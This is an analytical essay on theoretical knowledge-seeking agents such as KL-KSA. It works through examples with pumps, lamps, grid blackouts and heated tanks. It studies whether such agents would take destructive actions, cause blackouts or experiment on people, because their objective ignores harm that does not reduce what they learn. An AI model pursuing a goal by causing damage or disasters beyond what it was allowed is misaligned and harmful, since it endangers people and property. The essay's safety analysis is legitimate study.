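# Drastic and destructive experiments by agents that maximize information gain

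## What is an agent that seeks only information, and what is feared of it?

A knowledge-seeking agent is a theoretical model of an artificial agent whose only goal is to learn how its environment works. Most artificial agents have other goals, such as scoring points in a game or delivering a parcel, and learn only as far as learning helps achieve them. A knowledge-seeking agent chooses each action solely for the information it expects to gain. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced the idea in its present form, and *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) developed the strict version called KL-KSA.

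Human scientists want other things besides knowledge, and those other wishes stop most of them from doing whatever would teach them the most. An agent that seeks only information has no such restraint, and people who worry about it mainly fear three kinds of behavior. It might take apart the things it studies, whether machines, animals or ecosystems, because much of how they work can't be seen from outside. It might set off rare events, such as a blackout or an epidemic, instead of waiting years for one to happen. And it might experiment on people. Each of these is an intervention, an action that changes a system in order to see how it responds, whereas passive observation leaves the system as it is. Some interventions are destructive experiments, after which the object can no longer be studied.

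*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) says that a superintelligent system might "kill or torture humans to understand us better", or might destroy the Earth "simply because such a thing has never been done before". It offers no argument for this. The sentence ends a passage on safe exploration, the problem of letting a machine try things out without doing damage. The passage starts with less extreme cases, such as a robot that might drive off a cliff because its learning rule occasionally calls for a random action, and a game-playing program that is rewarded for novelty and learns to avoid dying only because restarting the level is "boring". The paper connects these cases to the extreme ones only by remarking that safe exploration becomes more difficult as intelligence increases.

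The sentence also combines two motives. An agent that tortures people to understand them wants information, while one that destroys the Earth because nobody has done it before wants novelty. An act can be completely new and still teach the agent nothing if its outcome was never in doubt. Whether either fear applies to a knowledge-seeking agent depends on exactly what it maximizes, which is precisely defined for KL-KSA.

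### How the agent measures what it learns

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe the setting in which theorists study such agents. At each step the agent performs an action and the environment returns an observation. The record of all actions and observations so far is called the history. The setting is deliberately broader than that of standard learning theory, which tends to assume that the agent sees the complete state of its world and can always return to a state it has left. Here the world may be noisy and mostly hidden from the agent, and some changes may be permanent, which is why the question of destruction can arise.

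The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about how the environment responds to actions. Given any history and any next action, each hypothesis $\nu$ (nu) assigns a probability to every observation that might follow. We write $\nu(o)$ for the probability it assigns to the observation $o$ after the action under consideration. The agent gives each hypothesis a positive weight $w_\nu$, which is its credence in that hypothesis. The weights add up to 1, and the weights the agent holds before it has any evidence are its prior.

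A pump that has begun to rattle can serve as an example. Suppose that the agent considers only two explanations, a cracked valve and a worn bearing, and gives each a weight of 0.5. (A full hypothesis would also describe everything else that the agent could ever observe. Here both agree on all the rest.)

To forecast an observation, the agent averages the forecasts of its hypotheses, each according to its weight. The result is the mixture, written $\xi$ (xi):

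$$\xi(o) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(o)$$

Once the observation has arrived, Bayes' rule gives the new weights. The agent multiplies each old weight by the ratio between the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observation and the probability that the mixture gave to it:

$$w_{\nu|o} = w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(o)}{\xi(o)}$$

If a hypothesis gave the observation twice the probability that the mixture did, its weight doubles. If it gave the observation zero probability, its weight falls to zero and stays there.

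The agent also needs a number for how uncertain it still is. For this it uses entropy, measured in bits:

$$H(w) = -\sum_\nu w_\nu \log_2 w_\nu$$

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Two equally likely hypotheses give an entropy of 1 bit, eight equally likely ones give 3 bits, and a single hypothesis with weight 1 gives none. The information gain from an observation is the fall in entropy that it brings about, the entropy of the weights before the observation minus their entropy afterwards:

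$$IG(o) = H(w) - H(w_{\cdot|o})$$

This quantity replaces the reward used by an ordinary learning agent. Aslanides and colleagues note in their survey that, in implementation, this is the only difference between the knowledge-seeking agents and the reward-seeking agent they build on. The belief updating and planning stay the same.

The agent has to choose before it sees the result, so it needs the average gain over all the results that might come, each counted with the probability that the mixture gives it. This average is the expected information gain. It has a second form that is more useful for judging experiments, and the step from one to the other is short. Start from $H(w) - \sum_o \xi(o)\,H(w_{\cdot|o})$ and write out the entropies. By Bayes' rule, $\xi(o)\,w_{\nu|o}$ equals $w_\nu\,\nu(o)$, and the logarithm of the new weight splits into $\log_2 w_\nu$ plus $\log_2 \frac{\nu(o)}{\xi(o)}$.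 The parts with $\log_2 w_\nu$ add up, over all observations, to exactly $-H(w)$ and cancel the first term. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[IG] = \sum_\nu w_\nu \sum_o \nu(o)\log_2\frac{\nu(o)}{\xi(o)} = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,KL(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over possible observations, and $KL$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. $KL(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$ is the average, in a world where $\nu$ is true, of the logarithm of the ratio of $\nu$'s forecast to the forecast of the mixture $\xi$. It is zero when the two forecasts are the same and positive otherwise. The agent weights each hypothesis's divergence by its credence in that hypothesis before the experiment, then adds them up. The "KL" in KL-KSA refers to this divergence.

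In this form, the value of an experiment is how much the hypotheses' predictions about its outcome differ. If their predictions are all the same, every divergence is zero and the experiment has no value, however dramatic it is. KL-KSA would therefore not gain information from destroying the Earth merely because nobody had tried it, but only if its hypotheses made different predictions about what it would then observe.

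Suppose the agent can open the pump and see for certain which part has failed. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, so opening the pump is worth 1 bit. Now suppose the agent can only listen to the pump, and the sound points to the right part 90% of the time. After either result, the favored explanation has weight 0.9 and the other 0.1. The entropy of those weights is about 0.47 bits, so listening is worth about 0.53 bits. The second form gives the same figure. Under each hypothesis, one result has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, while the mixture gives each result 0.5, and $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log_2(0.1/0.5)$ is about 0.53.

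A test that is wrong one time in ten gives little more than half as much information as a certain one, because it leaves real doubt. Further listening reduces that doubt only gradually. If the errors are independent from one trial to the next, a second round of listening adds about 0.21 bits on average and a third about 0.12. The total approaches 1 bit, which is all the uncertainty there was at the start, so asking the same question again eventually gains the agent almost nothing.

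The agent can also become less certain for a while. Suppose the sound points to the valve the first time and to the bearing the second time. The weights return to 0.5 and 0.5 and the entropy to 1 bit, so the gain from the second observation, as defined above, is negative. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) uses a slightly different definition, in which the gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new weights from the old. Under that definition, the gain from the second observation is about 0.74 bits, because it changed the agent's beliefs a lot. The two definitions can give different gains for a single observation but have the same average, so an agent that chooses experiments by their average gain makes the same choices under either.

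### Planning, discounting and the end of a dilemma

So far the agent has valued one experiment at a time, and an agent that stopped there would behave foolishly. Walking across the building to reach the pump teaches it nothing about valves or bearings. If it always took the action with the highest immediate gain, it might never set out. KL-KSA therefore values whole courses of action. In the common case of a constant discount factor, the value of a policy (a rule that fixes an action for every possible history) is

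$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,IG(o_k)\right]$$

Here $t$ is the present step, $k$ runs over this step and all later ones, and $o_k$ is the observation at step $k$. The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a gain once for each step of delay. To find the best policy, the agent works through the tree of possible futures, choosing the action with the highest value at each of its own turns and averaging over the environment's responses according to the mixture. It also foresees its own learning, because the weights it will hold at each later branch depend on the observations that lead there. An action that brings no information itself gets value from the experiments it makes possible.

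The agent's patience depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose it must choose between listening to the pump now, for 0.53 bits, and waiting ten steps for a chance to open it, for 1 bit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the delayed bit has a present value of about 0.90, and the agent waits. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the present value is about 0.35, and the agent listens now. The hypotheses and tests are the same in both cases, so a description of what such an agent would do is incomplete without the discount factor.

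The planning horizon is the number of steps ahead that the agent takes into account. Discounting sets no sharp cutoff, so theorists use the effective horizon, the number of steps needed to cover all but a small fraction of the total weight. Covering 99% of the weight takes 459 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 44 steps with $\gamma = 0.9$. Planning that far takes a lot of computation because the tree branches at every step, so actual programs of this kind plan much less far ahead than the definition requires. In experiments by Aslanides and colleagues, the discount factor was 0.99 but the agents looked only six steps ahead.

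A knowledge-seeking agent does not face the trade-off between exploration and exploitation that an agent working for reward does. The reward-seeking agent must choose between exploiting, which means doing what has earned the most reward so far, and exploring, which means trying something that may turn out better or worse. Exploring gives up the reward that exploiting would have earned, and exploiting may leave a better option undiscovered. The best-known theoretical reward-seeking agent, Hutter's AIXI, weighs all computable hypotheses about its world and acts to maximize expected reward, but it explores too little to be sure of ending up with the best behavior. When an agent's reward is information, exploring is how it exploits, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that knowledge-seeking agents can concentrate on exploration alone.

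The survey's experiments show the difference on a small scale, in mazes made of tiles. A reward-seeking agent lost 1 point on an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall, while a special tile, the dispenser, gave it 100 points some of the time. In one maze this agent settled at a mediocre dispenser and never found a better one elsewhere. In a separate run, KL-KSA found a dispenser early, moved on, and had discovered more than 90% of its maze by step 440. It was still gathering information from tiles it had already visited, because it had not yet determined how often each one gave a reward.

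KL-KSA still observed the points, and it needed them to recognize a dispenser, which looked like any empty tile until it gave out points. It treated a collision that lost the other agent 10 points as data about where the walls were. Its only reason to avoid the collision was the wasted step.

Agents that seek reward can also explore this way. Lattimore designed BayesExp, which normally seeks reward but switches to the policy of KL-KSA for one effective horizon whenever the expected information gain rises above a threshold. Unlike the plain reward-seeker, it comes to perform as well as possible on average over time. But reward plays no part in its choices while it follows KL-KSA's policy, so any conclusion about how harmful KL-KSA is also applies to BayesExp during those periods.

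### From the 2011 agent to KL-KSA

Orseau originally wanted an agent that needed no "teacher", his word for whoever supplies AIXI's rewards and so decides what the agent is for. He placed this agent halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that learns from a stream of data without acting on the world. The agent's goal was to explore its whole world optimally.

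*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, compares this early agent, which seeks knowledge, with three others that seek reward, a fixed goal and correct predictions. The four differ only in their utility functions and horizons. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is minus the probability that its prior gave to the history so far, so it prefers histories that it thought improbable. Its horizon function counts only the utility at a single step a fixed distance ahead, so the agent aims to know as much as possible at that step, regardless of how much it learns before then. Ring and Orseau describe it as learning most when its expectations are most violated.

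In the 2011 setting, a less probable history gives the agent more knowledge because every hypothesis is deterministic, meaning it predicts exactly one observation for each action. Each observation therefore either agrees with a hypothesis or refutes it. The probability of the history is the combined weight of the surviving hypotheses, so making it small means refuting as many as possible. With eight equally likely hypotheses, an observation that leaves two has a probability of one quarter and reduces the entropy from 3 bits to 1. An observation that leaves only one is less probable and gives the full 3 bits of information.

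The equivalence fails when hypotheses can include chance, because this early type of agent, called entropy-seeking, then finds pure noise rewarding. Orseau and colleagues replaced improbability with the information gain described above, which also let them define the agent for any countable collection of hypotheses about environments that involve chance. They were most interested in the collection of all such environments that a computer could simulate, with a prior derived from Solomonoff's that gives simpler hypotheses more weight. They proved that KL-KSA does not mistake noise for information, that it avoids actions leading into inescapable traps, and that it learns the true environment in the sense that it comes to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

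The agent's need to predict the results of actions it doesn't take affects the risk of harm. To reach its goal, it must learn what would happen if it opened the pump, even if it never does. Whether it can learn this without opening the pump depends on how relevant its other evidence is to the inside of pumps.

The underlying measure is older than either version. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* traces knowledge seeking through information gain back to work by Storck and colleagues in 1995. It treats KL-KSA as one of a family of "intrinsic motivations", drives that do not depend on external reward.

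With the universal collection of hypotheses, no program can compute KL-KSA's choices exactly. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that, for a finite planning horizon, a program's successive guesses can eventually settle on a policy as close to the best as one likes, although the program may never be able to tell that they have settled. Conclusions about KL-KSA therefore apply to an agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to learn. A weaker machine with the same goal might do less damage because it foresees fewer instructive experiments, or more damage because it misjudges their results.

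### The missing term

The formula for $V$ contains probabilities, logarithms of probabilities and a discount factor. None of these represents injury, cost, consent or the worth of the thing under study. Suppose that listening to the pump and flooding the building each yield 0.53 bits and leave the agent with the same opportunities afterwards. KL-KSA then scores the two equally, and if flooding yields 0.54 bits instead, it chooses flooding.

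The agent gets no credit for the flood itself, either. If the figures were reversed, it would leave the building dry to gain the same hundredth of a bit. The objective does not contain the cruelty that some people read into the torture Williams and Yampolskiy imagine.

The agent's choices are unaffected by external value, meaning whatever matters to others but does not change what the agent can learn. Damage counts only if it changes future observations. If the flood ruined instruments that the agent needed for its next ten experiments, the lost bits would lower the value of flooding, and might well be enough to stop the agent from choosing it. If the flood ruined only somebody's home, the value of flooding would not change. So whether KL-KSA would do the things that people fear depends on how many bits dismantling, provoking and experimenting on people would yield over its whole horizon,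 compared with gentler ways of settling the same questions.

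## When does causing an event teach more than watching for it?

The agent can choose to leave everything alone and watch. Since it takes the action with the highest value, that action is never worth less than watching. The same holds for whole policies, because "watch at every step" is one of them.

This is true by definition and settles very little, since it would hold even if watching were always the best choice. We need to know how much more an agent learns by intervening, and on which questions, because an agent that could gain only a hundredth of a bit from causing a blackout could usually learn more by doing something else.

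Statisticians had a measure for such comparisons long before anyone designed a knowledge-seeking agent. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, combined Shannon's information theory with a prior over possible states of the world to define the expected information gain of a single step. He intended it for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". A statistician normally uses it to choose from a short list of experiments that somebody already finds acceptable, whereas KL-KSA applies it to every action available to it.

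### Two lamps that always agree

Intervention has its clearest advantage when the agent wants to know which of two things causes the other. Suppose a plant has two warning lamps, X and Y. Every morning both are on or both are off, equally often and in no pattern. A wire connects them, but the wiring diagram is lost. Either X drives Y, so that Y copies X, or Y drives X. The agent gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5.

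The agent learns nothing about the wire by watching the lamps. Under both hypotheses, the lamps are both on with probability 0.5 and both off with probability 0.5. The mixture gives the same probabilities, so Bayes' rule leaves the weights unchanged, and the agent gains 0 bits no matter how many mornings it watches.

Now the agent fixes X in the "on" position one evening and looks at Y the next morning. If X drives Y, Y is on for certain. If Y drives X, the agent's hand on X makes no difference to Y, which is on with probability 0.5 as usual. The mixture gives 0.75 to "on" and 0.25 to "off", and the expected information gain is

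$$0.5\left(\log_2\frac{1}{0.75}\right)+0.5\left(0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.75}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.25}\right)\approx 0.31$$

This average combines two outcomes. One time in four, Y is off, which rules out X as the driver and yields the full bit. Otherwise Y is on, the odds move to two to one in favor of X, and the gain is only about 0.08 bits. As with repeated listening to the pump, later trials yield less. The second adds about 0.24 bits on average and the third about 0.17. Five trials together yield 0.90 bits and ten yield 0.99.

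When two variables have a direct link and an experimenter sets one of them, that variable is the cause if the two remain dependent and the effect if they become independent. This inference is standard, and *Bayesian sample size determination for causal discovery* (2022) works it out for larger networks.

If the lamps react immediately, the agent can learn more by looking before it intervenes. It waits until both are off, switches X on and looks at Y again. Y comes on if X drives it and stays off if not, so a single trial yields the full bit. Watching alone gives no information here, but looking first more than triples the information gained from the intervention.

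The lamps are an extreme case, because they agree perfectly and the agent knows that a wire exists. *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (Lungu, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a more realistic case with two quantities, such as the temperature and pressure in a tank. The first may drive the second, the second may drive the first, or the two may be unconnected. If one drives the other, the affected quantity is a multiple of the other plus Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, and the learner does not know how strong the noise is.

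When a link existed and the learner only watched, its weight on the true direction settled at a constant below 1, however much data arrived. The constant depended on the prior and could differ from one half, so watching could shift the learner's opinion somewhat, but the learner could not tell whether the shift was toward the truth. In one simulation, it was toward the wrong direction.

Once a fixed share of the data came from interventions, the remaining doubt shrank exponentially with the number of samples. For a simulated case in which the experimenter set the true cause, the rates that Lungu and colleagues give imply that the doubt falls tenfold with about every 4 samples if a tenth of the samples come from watching. It takes about 8 samples if half do and 33 if nine tenths do. (The rates describe large samples, so they are only a guide to small ones.)

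This speed disappears when the two quantities have no connection. Uncertainty then falls only with the square root of the number of samples, however much the agent intervenes, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as much data.

Interventions can also miss a causal link. If the experimenter sets only the variable that is the effect, the other variable does not respond, just as it would not if the two were unconnected. Lungu and colleagues found that in this case the learner needed both observation, to show that a link exists, and intervention, to show its direction.

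The lamp example gives the same result in bits. Suppose the agent has not yet seen the lamps and gives equal weight to three hypotheses, that X drives Y, that Y drives X, and that they have no connection. Its uncertainty is then 1.58 bits. One morning of watching would give about 0.32 bits, because unconnected lamps would disagree half of the time, while fixing X would give about 0.25. KL-KSA, looking one step ahead, would start by watching and would use the switch only when the lamps had agreed often enough to make a connection likely. Neither watching alone nor fixing X alone could ever settle more than 0.92 of the 1.58 bits, though an agent that could also set Y could settle more without watching.

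In larger systems, you can still learn a good deal by watching. *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (Eberhardt, 2012) gives an example with five variables, which allow 29,281 possible arrangements of causes if loops are excluded. Watching narrows these to 12. If all the arrangements were equally likely at the start, watching would cut the uncertainty from 14.8 bits to 3.6, removing about three quarters of it. At most two well-chosen experiments are then needed to find the right arrangement.

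Eberhardt also cites a general limit: if there are no hidden common causes, an experimenter can find the complete causal structure of $N$ variables in at most $\lfloor\log_2 N\rfloor+1$ experiments, or ten for a thousand variables. Each experiment is a long series of trials, though, and the number is this small only because the experimenter sets many variables at once. When every variable in a group has a direct link to every other, the efficient design sets half of the group together. An agent that wanted to finish in few experiments would therefore have a reason to disturb much of a system at the same time.

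*Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) points out that some causal structures may remain indistinguishable even after an intervention.

These results describe ideal learners, and actual programs may not gain the same advantage from intervening. *CausalBench* (Chevalley et al., 2022) used more than 400,000 samples from experiments that perturbed genes in single cells to test methods for working out which genes influence which others. Methods that used the interventional data did no better than methods that used observational data alone. The methods themselves were probably at fault, because several new ones in a follow-up contest, *The CausalBench challenge* (2023), improved steadily as they received more interventional data. A program that valued experiments by its own measured progress would have had little reason to perturb genes with the older methods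 until it adopted the newer ones.

### Waiting for a rare event

No amount of watching shows how the lamps are wired, whereas anyone who waited long enough for a rare event would see its consequences.

Suppose an agent knows that a regional grid has a 0.001 chance of a total blackout each year, but not which of eight districts would be the last to get power back. It considers all eight equally likely, so its uncertainty is 3 bits. The same district would be last every time, so observing one blackout would settle the question.

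A year of waiting for a blackout yields 3 bits with probability 0.001 and nothing otherwise, which is 0.003 bits on average. The chance of at least one blackout in a century is $1-0.999^{100}$, or about 0.095, so waiting that long yields about 0.29 bits on average. Causing the blackout yields 3 bits at once, a thousand times the average from a year of waiting and about ten times the average from a century.

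How much the delay matters depends on the discount factor. If $\gamma$ applies to each year, the value of waiting for as long as it takes is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(0.999\,\gamma)^k\times 0.003=\frac{0.003}{1-0.999\,\gamma}$$

This is about 0.27 bits with $\gamma=0.99$, about 1.5 with 0.999 and about 2.7 with 0.9999. An extremely patient agent gives up little by waiting, especially since it can study other things in the meantime. But agents that act many times a day discount at every step. Even with one step per day and $\gamma=0.99$, a year's delay cuts the value of a gain to less than 3%, so waiting for the blackout is worth practically nothing.

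The figure 0.001 affects only the value of waiting. Causing the blackout is worth 3 bits whether blackouts happen every year or once in a million years. Rarity is a reason to cause an event only because the agent would learn little by waiting for it. If the agent already knows which district would be last, causing the blackout is worth 0 bits, however rare blackouts are.

The blackout is also worth 0 bits if the last district is a matter of luck and the agent knows the odds, because all its hypotheses then give each district a probability of one eighth and the outcome favors none of them. The older entropy-seeking agent would value that blackout at 3 bits, and the next one at 3 bits too. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) found that entropy-seeking agents in a maze with a source of noise got stuck on the noise and did not explore, while the agent driven by information gain explored normally. The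 two goals can therefore lead to opposite choices about the same disaster, and the fear that an agent would set off rare events for their own sake fits the entropy-seeking agent better.

Most actual cases lie between ignorance and certainty. An agent that is 99% sure of one district, and divides the remaining 1% among the other seven, would gain about 0.11 bits from causing the blackout. That is a fifth of what it would gain from listening to the rattling pump. (All these figures assume that the blackout leaves the agent itself able to go on learning.)

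### Experiments that win under any measure

The agent's preference for causing the blackout might come from some feature of entropy or of its prior. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) provides a way to check, because it compares experiments without relying on either. It defines one experiment as more informative than another if, for any decision that depends on the result and any possible losses, anything achievable with the second is also achievable with the first.

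Ginebra (2007) explains an equivalent test that is easier to apply in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*. The first experiment is at least as informative as the second if someone could use its result and a source of random numbers to produce data just like the second experiment's, without otherwise knowing which hypothesis is true. Opening the pump passes this test against listening to it, because anyone who has seen the broken part can imitate the result of listening by naming the right part nine times out of ten and the wrong part otherwise.

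The blackout passes this test too. Waiting a year is equivalent to causing the blackout, noting the last district, and then discarding the note with probability 999 in 1,000. The conclusion therefore holds for any prior over the eight districts. It also holds for any use of the answer because, as QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains, every Bayesian decision-maker can expect to do at least as well with the more informative signal.

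Replacing entropy with another measure of uncertainty would not remove the preference either, so it would not make a knowledge-seeking agent leave the grid alone. Lindley's measure respects Blackwell's ordering, and Ginebra argues that any acceptable measure must, because it would be "silly" to rate an experiment above another whose results could be used to simulate it.

But Blackwell's ordering is only partial, and often neither of two experiments can imitate the other. The three hypotheses about the lamps are an example. Fixing X gives the same results whether Y drives X or the lamps have no connection, and adding random numbers to those results can't help tell which is true. Watching gives the same results whichever way the wire runs. In such cases, the agent's choice does depend on its prior and its measure of information.

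The blackout also belongs in this class if the agent does not know how often blackouts happen, because waiting can then teach it something that causing one cannot. Suppose the annual chance is either 0.001 or 0.01, with equal weight on each. A year of waiting yields about 0.003 bits about the frequency. Nearly all of that comes from the small chance that a blackout happens, because a year without one is almost equally likely under both figures. Causing a blackout gives the agent no information about the frequency, although it still yields the 3 bits about the districts.

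Ginebra deliberately leaves the cost of experiments out of the comparison and notes that, in practice, people have to weigh information against cost. KL-KSA takes an experiment's downsides into account only when they reduce what it can learn.

Blackwell's own example concerns rarity and doesn't require the investigator to cause anything. He asked whether two characteristics with known overall frequencies occur together as often as chance would predict or at some other definite rate. The investigator can sample individuals with the first characteristic, without the first, with the second or without the second. Blackwell showed that sampling from the rarest of these groups is the most informative.

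Suppose 1% of a company's pumps came from a small supplier, and 30% of all the company's pumps leak. The supplier's pumps leak at either the ordinary 30% or 60%, and the agent considers the two rates equally likely. Inspecting one of the supplier's pumps yields about 0.067 bits of information about which rate is correct. Inspecting a pump picked at random from the whole stock yields about 0.0007 bits, because 99 times in 100 it comes from somewhere else. Choosing one of the supplier's pumps therefore yields about a hundred times as much information, without altering any pump.

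Part of the apparent advantage of acting comes from choosing what to look at. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) defines active learning broadly enough to cover both, as any situation in which an agent looks for data instead of waiting to receive it. Such a learner needs less data because it requests only data that might change its hypothesis. By this definition, an astronomer who chooses where to point a telescope is learning actively, even though she cannot affect the stars.

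### When watching is enough

Sometimes an intervention happens without the agent causing it. Suppose lamp X has a loose contact that, on one morning in ten, sets it on or off at random, whatever the wire does. If X drives Y, Y follows and the lamps still agree. If Y drives X, the lamps disagree on 5% of mornings, and a single disagreement shows that Y drives X. Each morning of watching therefore gives about 0.025 bits at first, compared with 0 without the loose contact.

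*On the Sample Complexity of Causal Discovery and the Value of Domain Expertise* (2021) proposes to value an intervention by the number of samples needed to reach the same confidence without it. By that standard, fixing X by hand for one night gives as much confidence as about 14 mornings of watching the loose contact, and if the contact were not loose, no number of mornings would be enough.

Eberhardt notes that watching alone can identify which variable causes which if each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus non-Gaussian noise. Lungu and colleagues' impossibility proof applies to the Gaussian case.

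It is less clear how well this works on real data. In *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, Mooij and Peters (2014) assembled 100 pairs of variables with known causal directions, from fields such as meteorology, medicine and economics. One of the best methods, which examines the noise, identified the right direction in 63% of cases, give or take 10 points. Starting from even odds, a method that is right 63% of the time provides about 0.05 bits, and one that is right 73% of the time provides about 0.16 bits. Both are well below the 0.31 bits gained by fixing lamp X for a single night. Observation can distinguish cause from effect in real data, but by these figures an agent still has plenty to gain from intervening.

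Records of past events are another substitute. If a report says which district was last in an earlier blackout, reading it yields the same 3 bits as causing a new one, and probably takes fewer steps. Suppose the report is wrong one time in ten, with the errors spread evenly over the other seven districts. Reading it still yields about 2.25 bits and leaves 0.75 to be gained from a blackout. An agent can also watch many places at once instead of watching one for a long time. If a thousand separate grids were built alike and had the same weak district, watching them all for a year would yield about 1.9 bits, compared with 0.003 for watching one.

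The agent may also be able to find the answer through harmless tests, such as tests on an isolated section of the grid. It would learn more from such a test if its hypotheses closely linked the small case to the large one. The test would give all 3 bits if each hypothesis about the last district predicted a different test result, and none if the hypotheses differed only about the full grid.

Knowing what causes what likewise lets an investigator learn more from harmless evidence. *Learning and Sampling of Atomic Interventions from Observations* (Bhattacharyya, 2020) assumes that the investigator already knows which variables influence which. For a class of causal arrangements that Tian and Pearl exactly characterized, observation is then enough to predict what would happen if somebody set a given variable by hand. The number of observations needed grows roughly in proportion to the number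 of variables, and halving the error takes about four times as many. Among other conditions, the value to be set must, roughly speaking, occur often enough without intervention. The method could not help with the lamps, where the arrangement of causes was in doubt.

Good generalization lowers the value of a drastic experiment, but not quite to zero. An agent that considers all computable hypotheses always keeps some weight on those in which the full grid behaves unlike its parts. Such a hypothesis usually takes longer to write down than one without the exception, so it starts with less weight, but harmless tests can't refute it. The nearly certain agent's 0.11 bits come from this remaining weight. Almost any new question would offer more information, but an agent with a long horizon might still run the drastic experiment once the new questions ran out.

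Finally, an intervention can break the causal link the agent wanted to learn about, because setting a variable by hand cuts it off from its normal causes. Eberhardt's simplest example has only two hypotheses, that X causes Y or that the two are unconnected. Setting Y is useless here because neither hypothesis predicts any effect on X. If the lamps are tested under these two hypotheses, watching yields 0.31 bits a morning at first and setting Y yields none, which is the original calculation with the roles exchanged.

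Watching can speed up learning even when the experimenter sets the true cause. Lungu and colleagues found that mixing watching with intervening gave the fastest learning when the causal link was of moderate strength and they set the cause to a value within its natural spread. When they set it further out, watching no longer sped up learning.

The same difficulty applies to birds and blackouts. A researcher who wants to know how a flock chooses its feeding ground learns little from birds that she has caught and fed herself. If an agent wants to know which district would be last to regain power after an ice storm, causing a blackout by opening the breakers may not tell it, because the lines are still standing. The agent gains the 3 bits only if the artificial blackout runs the same course as the natural one. An agent that doubted this would have to reproduce more of the storm's effects or wait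 for a real storm.

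## Do stronger and less predictable interventions teach more?

Some interventions, such as switching on a lamp, are all-or-nothing, but most vary in strength. An agent that wants to know how a tank of water responds to its heater can add a little heat or a lot. If stronger interventions always taught more, an agent with no regard for damage would use the strongest one available.

### Pushing along a straight line

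Suppose the tank's temperature changes in proportion to the extra heat, and the thermometer is imprecise:

$$y = \theta u + \varepsilon$$

The agent chooses the push $u$, the amount of extra heat, and wants to learn the effect $\theta$ (theta), the change per unit of push. The reading $y$ includes Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Before the test, the agent's belief about $\theta$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma_\theta^2$.

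In this case Bayes' rule reduces to adding up precisions, where the precision of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance. The test adds a precision that grows with the square of the push:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{after}}^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_\theta^2}+\frac{u^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

A Gaussian belief with variance $s^2$ has an entropy of $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\,s^2)$ bits. Subtracting the entropy after the test from the entropy before it cancels the constants and leaves

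$$\mathbb{E}[IG]=\frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_{\text{after}}^2}=\frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{u^2\,\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

If both variances are 1, a push of 1 yields 0.5 bits, a push of 10 yields 3.3 and a push of 100 yields 6.6. The response grows with the push while the noise stays the same size, so the agent measures the effect more precisely.

The information gained from several pushes depends on the sum of their squared strengths. One push of 10 gives as much information as a hundred pushes of 1, so an agent with little time has a strong reason to push hard. With $\gamma=0.99$, a hundred gentle pushes, one per step, have a present value of about 2.8 bits, compared with 3.3 for the single hard push. With $\gamma=0.9$, their value drops to about 1.5 bits. The gentle pushes also take up a hundred steps in which the agent could have studied something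 else.

The information gained grows slowly with the strength of the push, though. Once the push is large, each doubling adds about 1 bit. Going from 100 to 200 adds about as much information as going from 10 to 20, but with ten times as much additional heat. If the damage rises in proportion to the push, each further bit requires twice as much additional damage as the one before. Someone who cared about the tank would soon stop, but KL-KSA doesn't count the damage, and for any push there is a stronger one that teaches more.

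An experimenter who applies the formula therefore has to set a limit, and the best test is then at that limit. *Bayesian Active Learning for Discrete Latent Variable Models* (2022) notes that in linear models with Gaussian noise and several inputs, the inputs that maximize information have the greatest overall strength the experimenter allows, so the program in its simulations chose only among full-strength inputs that differed in direction.

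### When the line bends

All of this assumes that the response is a straight line, however hard the agent pushes. MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, derived three criteria for choosing informative data and warned that all of them assume the hypothesis space is correct, "which may prove to be their main weakness". The liquid in a real tank can boil, and an agent whose hypotheses were all straight lines would draw the wrong conclusion from a push that boiled it.

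KL-KSA's much larger collection of hypotheses does include ones in which the line bends. Suppose a learner cares only about the response to a push of 1. If the line is certainly straight, a push of 10 is still the best test, giving 3.3 bits about that response against 0.5 from a push of 1. If the line may bend, the responses to the two pushes are no longer perfectly correlated, and the push of 10 is less informative. It gives about 1.2 bits if the correlation is 0.9. The two pushes are equally good at a correlation of about 0.7. At 0.5, the push of 10 gives only 0.2 bits, so the push of 1 is better.

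One of MacKay's aims is to gain information about a limited region of inputs, and an engineer who only runs the heater at low power would choose it. KL-KSA does not limit the region. Its hypotheses cover every setting of the heater, so it counts what a push of 10 teaches about pushes of 10. A push of 10 therefore still provides 3.3 bits in total, even if almost none of that information applies to ordinary use.

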